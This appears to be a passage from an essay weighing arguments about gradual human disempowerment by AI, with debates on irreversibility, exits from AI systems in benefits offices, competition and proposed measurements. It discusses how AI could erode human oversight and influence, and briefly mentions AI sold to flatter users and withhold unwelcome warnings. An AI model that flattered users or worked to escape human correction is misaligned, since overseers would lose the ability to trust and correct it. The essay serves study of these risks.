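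Kulveit and colleagues' main argument for irreversibility is that people would lose the means to correct the problem as it grew. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because the police may refuse to break them up. AI could make both less effective. They add that people and companies have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the skills needed to do without AI may start to disappear before AI has replaced anyone.

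This is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has observed a society going through it. The paper doesn't identify a point of no return. It lists finding such thresholds as a research question and says that people can still intervene. The evidence from single institutions doesn't show a point of no return either, because rebuilding lost skills at a weapons plant or a shipyard took years and a great deal of money but succeeded. In those cases, a government wanted the skill back and had the power to pay for it.

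In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when people can no longer realistically back out from the later point when the worst harm arrives. He quotes a forecast by the AI researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but human extinction only after ten to twenty. Such forecasts are guesses, but they raise the possibility that life could seem normal for years after the last chance to back out has passed.

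Some individual steps can't be undone, such as releasing an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. But governments can still control newer and more capable models, as they did when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026. Mowshowitz therefore looks too pessimistic in thinking it possible that the release of DeepSeek's R1 had already left humanity with no way out that it was willing to take. Local and global reversibility can also conflict. A benefits office that keeps an open-weight model in reserve can leave its supplier more easily because nobody can recall its copy, which is also why no government could withdraw the model everywhere.

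### Why exits may not add up

Suppose all the benefits offices in a country return to human work. Claimants can again talk to somebody who understands their case, and the state again employs caseworkers who might refuse to apply an unlawful rule. But if AI companies pay most of the country's taxes, those taxes also fund most of the caseworkers' wages, so the return to human work doesn't make the government any more dependent on people for revenue.

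Some exits would protect people's influence more than others. If a thousand offices stopped using AI to sort their email, it would make almost no difference. But if a police force or an army went back to relying on human judgement, it would again depend on people who could refuse to act against the public. Exits by courts and election offices would also matter, because people use them to correct other institutions.

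The people who would have to order an exit may also depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A minister deciding whether to withdraw a claims system would probably ask an AI system to compare the options. The advice could be honest and still favour keeping the system, because the cost of retraining caseworkers is easier to estimate than the value of being able to change course later. A minister who doubted the advice might need another AI system to check it.

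Other decision-makers may understand the problem and still gain from keeping the AI. The more they lose from a restriction, the stronger their reason to get around it, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Countries that held back might also end up weaker than those that didn't, which would leave the most powerful economies in the countries where people had the least influence. In the example of the ten benefits offices, a ministry could start a joint exit by paying the first few to leave. No ministry has authority over countries, so they would have to agree on such payments among themselves.

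*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen inside governments. In the scenario, AI systems that spread information favour whatever holds people's attention, so governments spend their money on visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Analysts who work on prevention leave or move to emergency work, and governments delegate more to AI because they have fewer people who can do the job. Eventually, rebuilding that expertise would cost more than any government is willing to divert from the latest crisis. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep following the values people gave them years earlier, and nobody still has the skill to challenge them.

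Sahoo simulated this process and found that human capacity passed the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest AI decisions and some protection for important but neglected problems delayed that point to 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about real governments. One assumption is that governments won't pay to rebuild expertise once it falls below a certain level. If they sometimes would, as the American nuclear weapons agency did with Fogbank, the loss might be slow and expensive to repair but not permanent. Sahoo's main remedy, a budget for long-term work that politicians can't divert in a crisis, would also suit an office's core team of caseworkers.

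### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it does. Some countries may also adopt AI much faster than others. Jedlička concludes that the process could split, stop or reverse.

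This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural result of current trends. Governments have cancelled automated systems after protests and lawsuits, which supports the objection. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance through taxes, regulation and stronger democratic processes, and they explain how some of these could backfire. But they don't explain when resistance would succeed. The tax example suggests that it has the best chance early, when a strike would still cost the government £40 billion.

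Conflict doesn't necessarily help people keep their influence either, because a country that fears its neighbour may automate its army sooner. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social processes that could change the course of AI, so the argument implies that more futures are possible, but not that the outcome will be better.

A different objection, from the Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that power would probably become concentrated among a small number of owners and officials. The post accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that they own the companies and would receive the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, developers could make so many copies that competition drove those wages close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. According to the post, there is no apparent reason why the few dozen people who run the leading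 governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power, especially if truthful AI systems warned them.

The post's argument depends on AI being aligned, meaning that it does what its developers or users want. The post gives a rough personal estimate that, if AI is aligned, all humans losing influence is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The estimate is uncertain, but the reasoning shows that a government that no longer needs most people is different from one that no person controls.

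For most people, though, it may not matter much whether a few people keep their influence or nobody does. A benefits claimant who can't influence the government is no better off because 30 other people can. Those 30 would also be the only ones able to reverse the arrangement, and they would have the least reason to. Owning shares protects people less than having a job that somebody needs done, because shares protect their owners only as long as the state enforces property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed human workers.

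The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to collude against people, so checks and balances should last. Mowshowitz replies that gradual disempowerment does not require collusion. AI systems could keep one another in check indefinitely without protecting people. If one company makes its AI wait for a manager's approval and a competitor lets its AI act at once, the competitor will tend to win, and the same applies to governments.

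David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, takes another objection more seriously and credits it to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If everyone had an AI system that truly represented their interests, those systems should find ways to stop the competition from harming everybody. Duvenaud concedes that the paper didn't address this directly, and he isn't certain of the answer, which depends on whether people find it easier or harder to cooperate when they all become smarter together. In his example, several small states with AI diplomats are in an arms race. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent more elaborate threats. A state that didn't fully understand a proposed deal might also refuse it for fear of losing power later.

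Benefits offices face a milder version of this problem. An AI adviser could work out a schedule of payments that would let all ten offices leave a failing system, then explain it to each of them. That would remove the obstacle if the offices had stayed only for lack of a plan, but not if each office's managers preferred the system for their own reasons.

The critics also disagree with Mowshowitz about when to act. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with the help of better AI than they have now. Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI for a solution could work as a last resort, but only if people haven't taken steps they can't undo. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that AI might reduce the effort a later correction takes, as well as making it harder to obtain.

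The post also attempts the strongest case against its own view, and describes that case as more convincing than expected. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users because customers prefer it, and stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Leaders would then miss warnings that the technology could have given them. The post still argues that this is unlikely to happen on a large scale, since a company's own employees would have good reasons to want truthful AI.

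### Is losing influence necessarily bad?

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Kulveit and colleagues' post, Matthew Barnett questions whether people should try to prevent their decline relative to AI at all. He points to the industrial revolution, when aristocrats lost influence but many still lived well, and most other people became better off. AI systems might similarly become more powerful than humans while trading with them and respecting their property. He adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains would count too.

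Another commenter, Ian Turner, asks what people could offer in trade once AI does almost everything better. Barnett answers that they could live off land, businesses and investments, as retired people do, and that the law could protect them from stronger AI systems as it protects individuals from the rest of society. Turner doubts that weaker creatures can use law to restrain stronger ones, since chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of their forests that way. Turner also expects AI to invest better than people and eventually own nearly everything.

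A simple calculation shows how both of them could be right. Suppose the law let AI systems own property, which it currently doesn't. People start with 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems start with 10% and earn 10% a year. If neither spends anything, AI systems will own half of all capital after about 47 years, and 90% after another 47. Yet by the time AI systems own half, people will be about ten times richer than at the start.

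Whether people can live well on what they have depends on prices. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have human representatives who honestly look after their interests. Even if the monkeys had investments, they might eventually have to sell the forest and then spend everything they had on rent. AI systems could bid up the price of land and energy in the same way, so people who were ten times richer might still be unable to afford a home.

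Duvenaud is also unconvinced by the suggestion that people could widen their moral concern to include AI, because if people change their values to welcome whoever takes over, any takeover becomes desirable by definition. Duvenaud would rather know whether the AI systems will care about people. But even someone who shares Barnett's hopes has a reason to keep the ability to back out, because nobody can tell in advance whether the decline would be peaceful.

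Piecemeal adoption could also make the decline hard to notice. Deciding one benefit claim is only a task. But if a system decides every claim, and its past decisions shape the rules for later ones, it has taken over part of governing, even though no single office would have decided to hand over that role.

### Signs that would tell the two views apart

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure human influence. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so a lasting fall in that share would show that the economy needed them less. Researchers could also track how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major corporate decisions it makes and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. These measures would show AI replacing people, but they would look much the same whether or not people could still reverse the change,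 and whether people were living well or badly.

Exits that happen after the staff have gone would be more informative. Suppose researchers follow 200 AI systems that have failed an independent test, 100 in offices that kept enough people to do the work and 100 in offices that didn't. If offices withdraw 60 systems in the first group and 50 in the second, institutions can usually overcome the loss of staff. If they withdraw 60 and 5, small losses of capacity do turn into lasting dependence. The researchers would have to count switches to another supplier separately. They would also learn more from offices that lost staff to an unexpected budget cut than from those that chose to let them go, because managers who made that choice may already have decided never to return to human work.

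Who can bring about an exit also matters. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes in some countries, researchers could check whether court rulings, elections and protests still end harmful systems there as often as elsewhere. This would test the idea that governments listen only to people they need. If that idea is right, such exits should be rarer in those countries, though they could also be rarer because the systems had improved and people had less to protest about.

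Countries that restrict AI will provide another test. If they keep their restrictions for years while their rivals automate, and other countries begin to copy them, Jedlička is right that societies can take different paths. If they repeatedly drop the restrictions because they are falling behind, competition is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Researchers could now test the hope that AI will warn people in time. They could give models from several developers the records of real government systems, some harmful and some sound, ask which ones to withdraw, and compare the advice with what officials do. If the models miss the harmful systems, leaders can't count on a warning. If the models identify them and officials keep them anyway, better advice won't be enough to bring about an exit.
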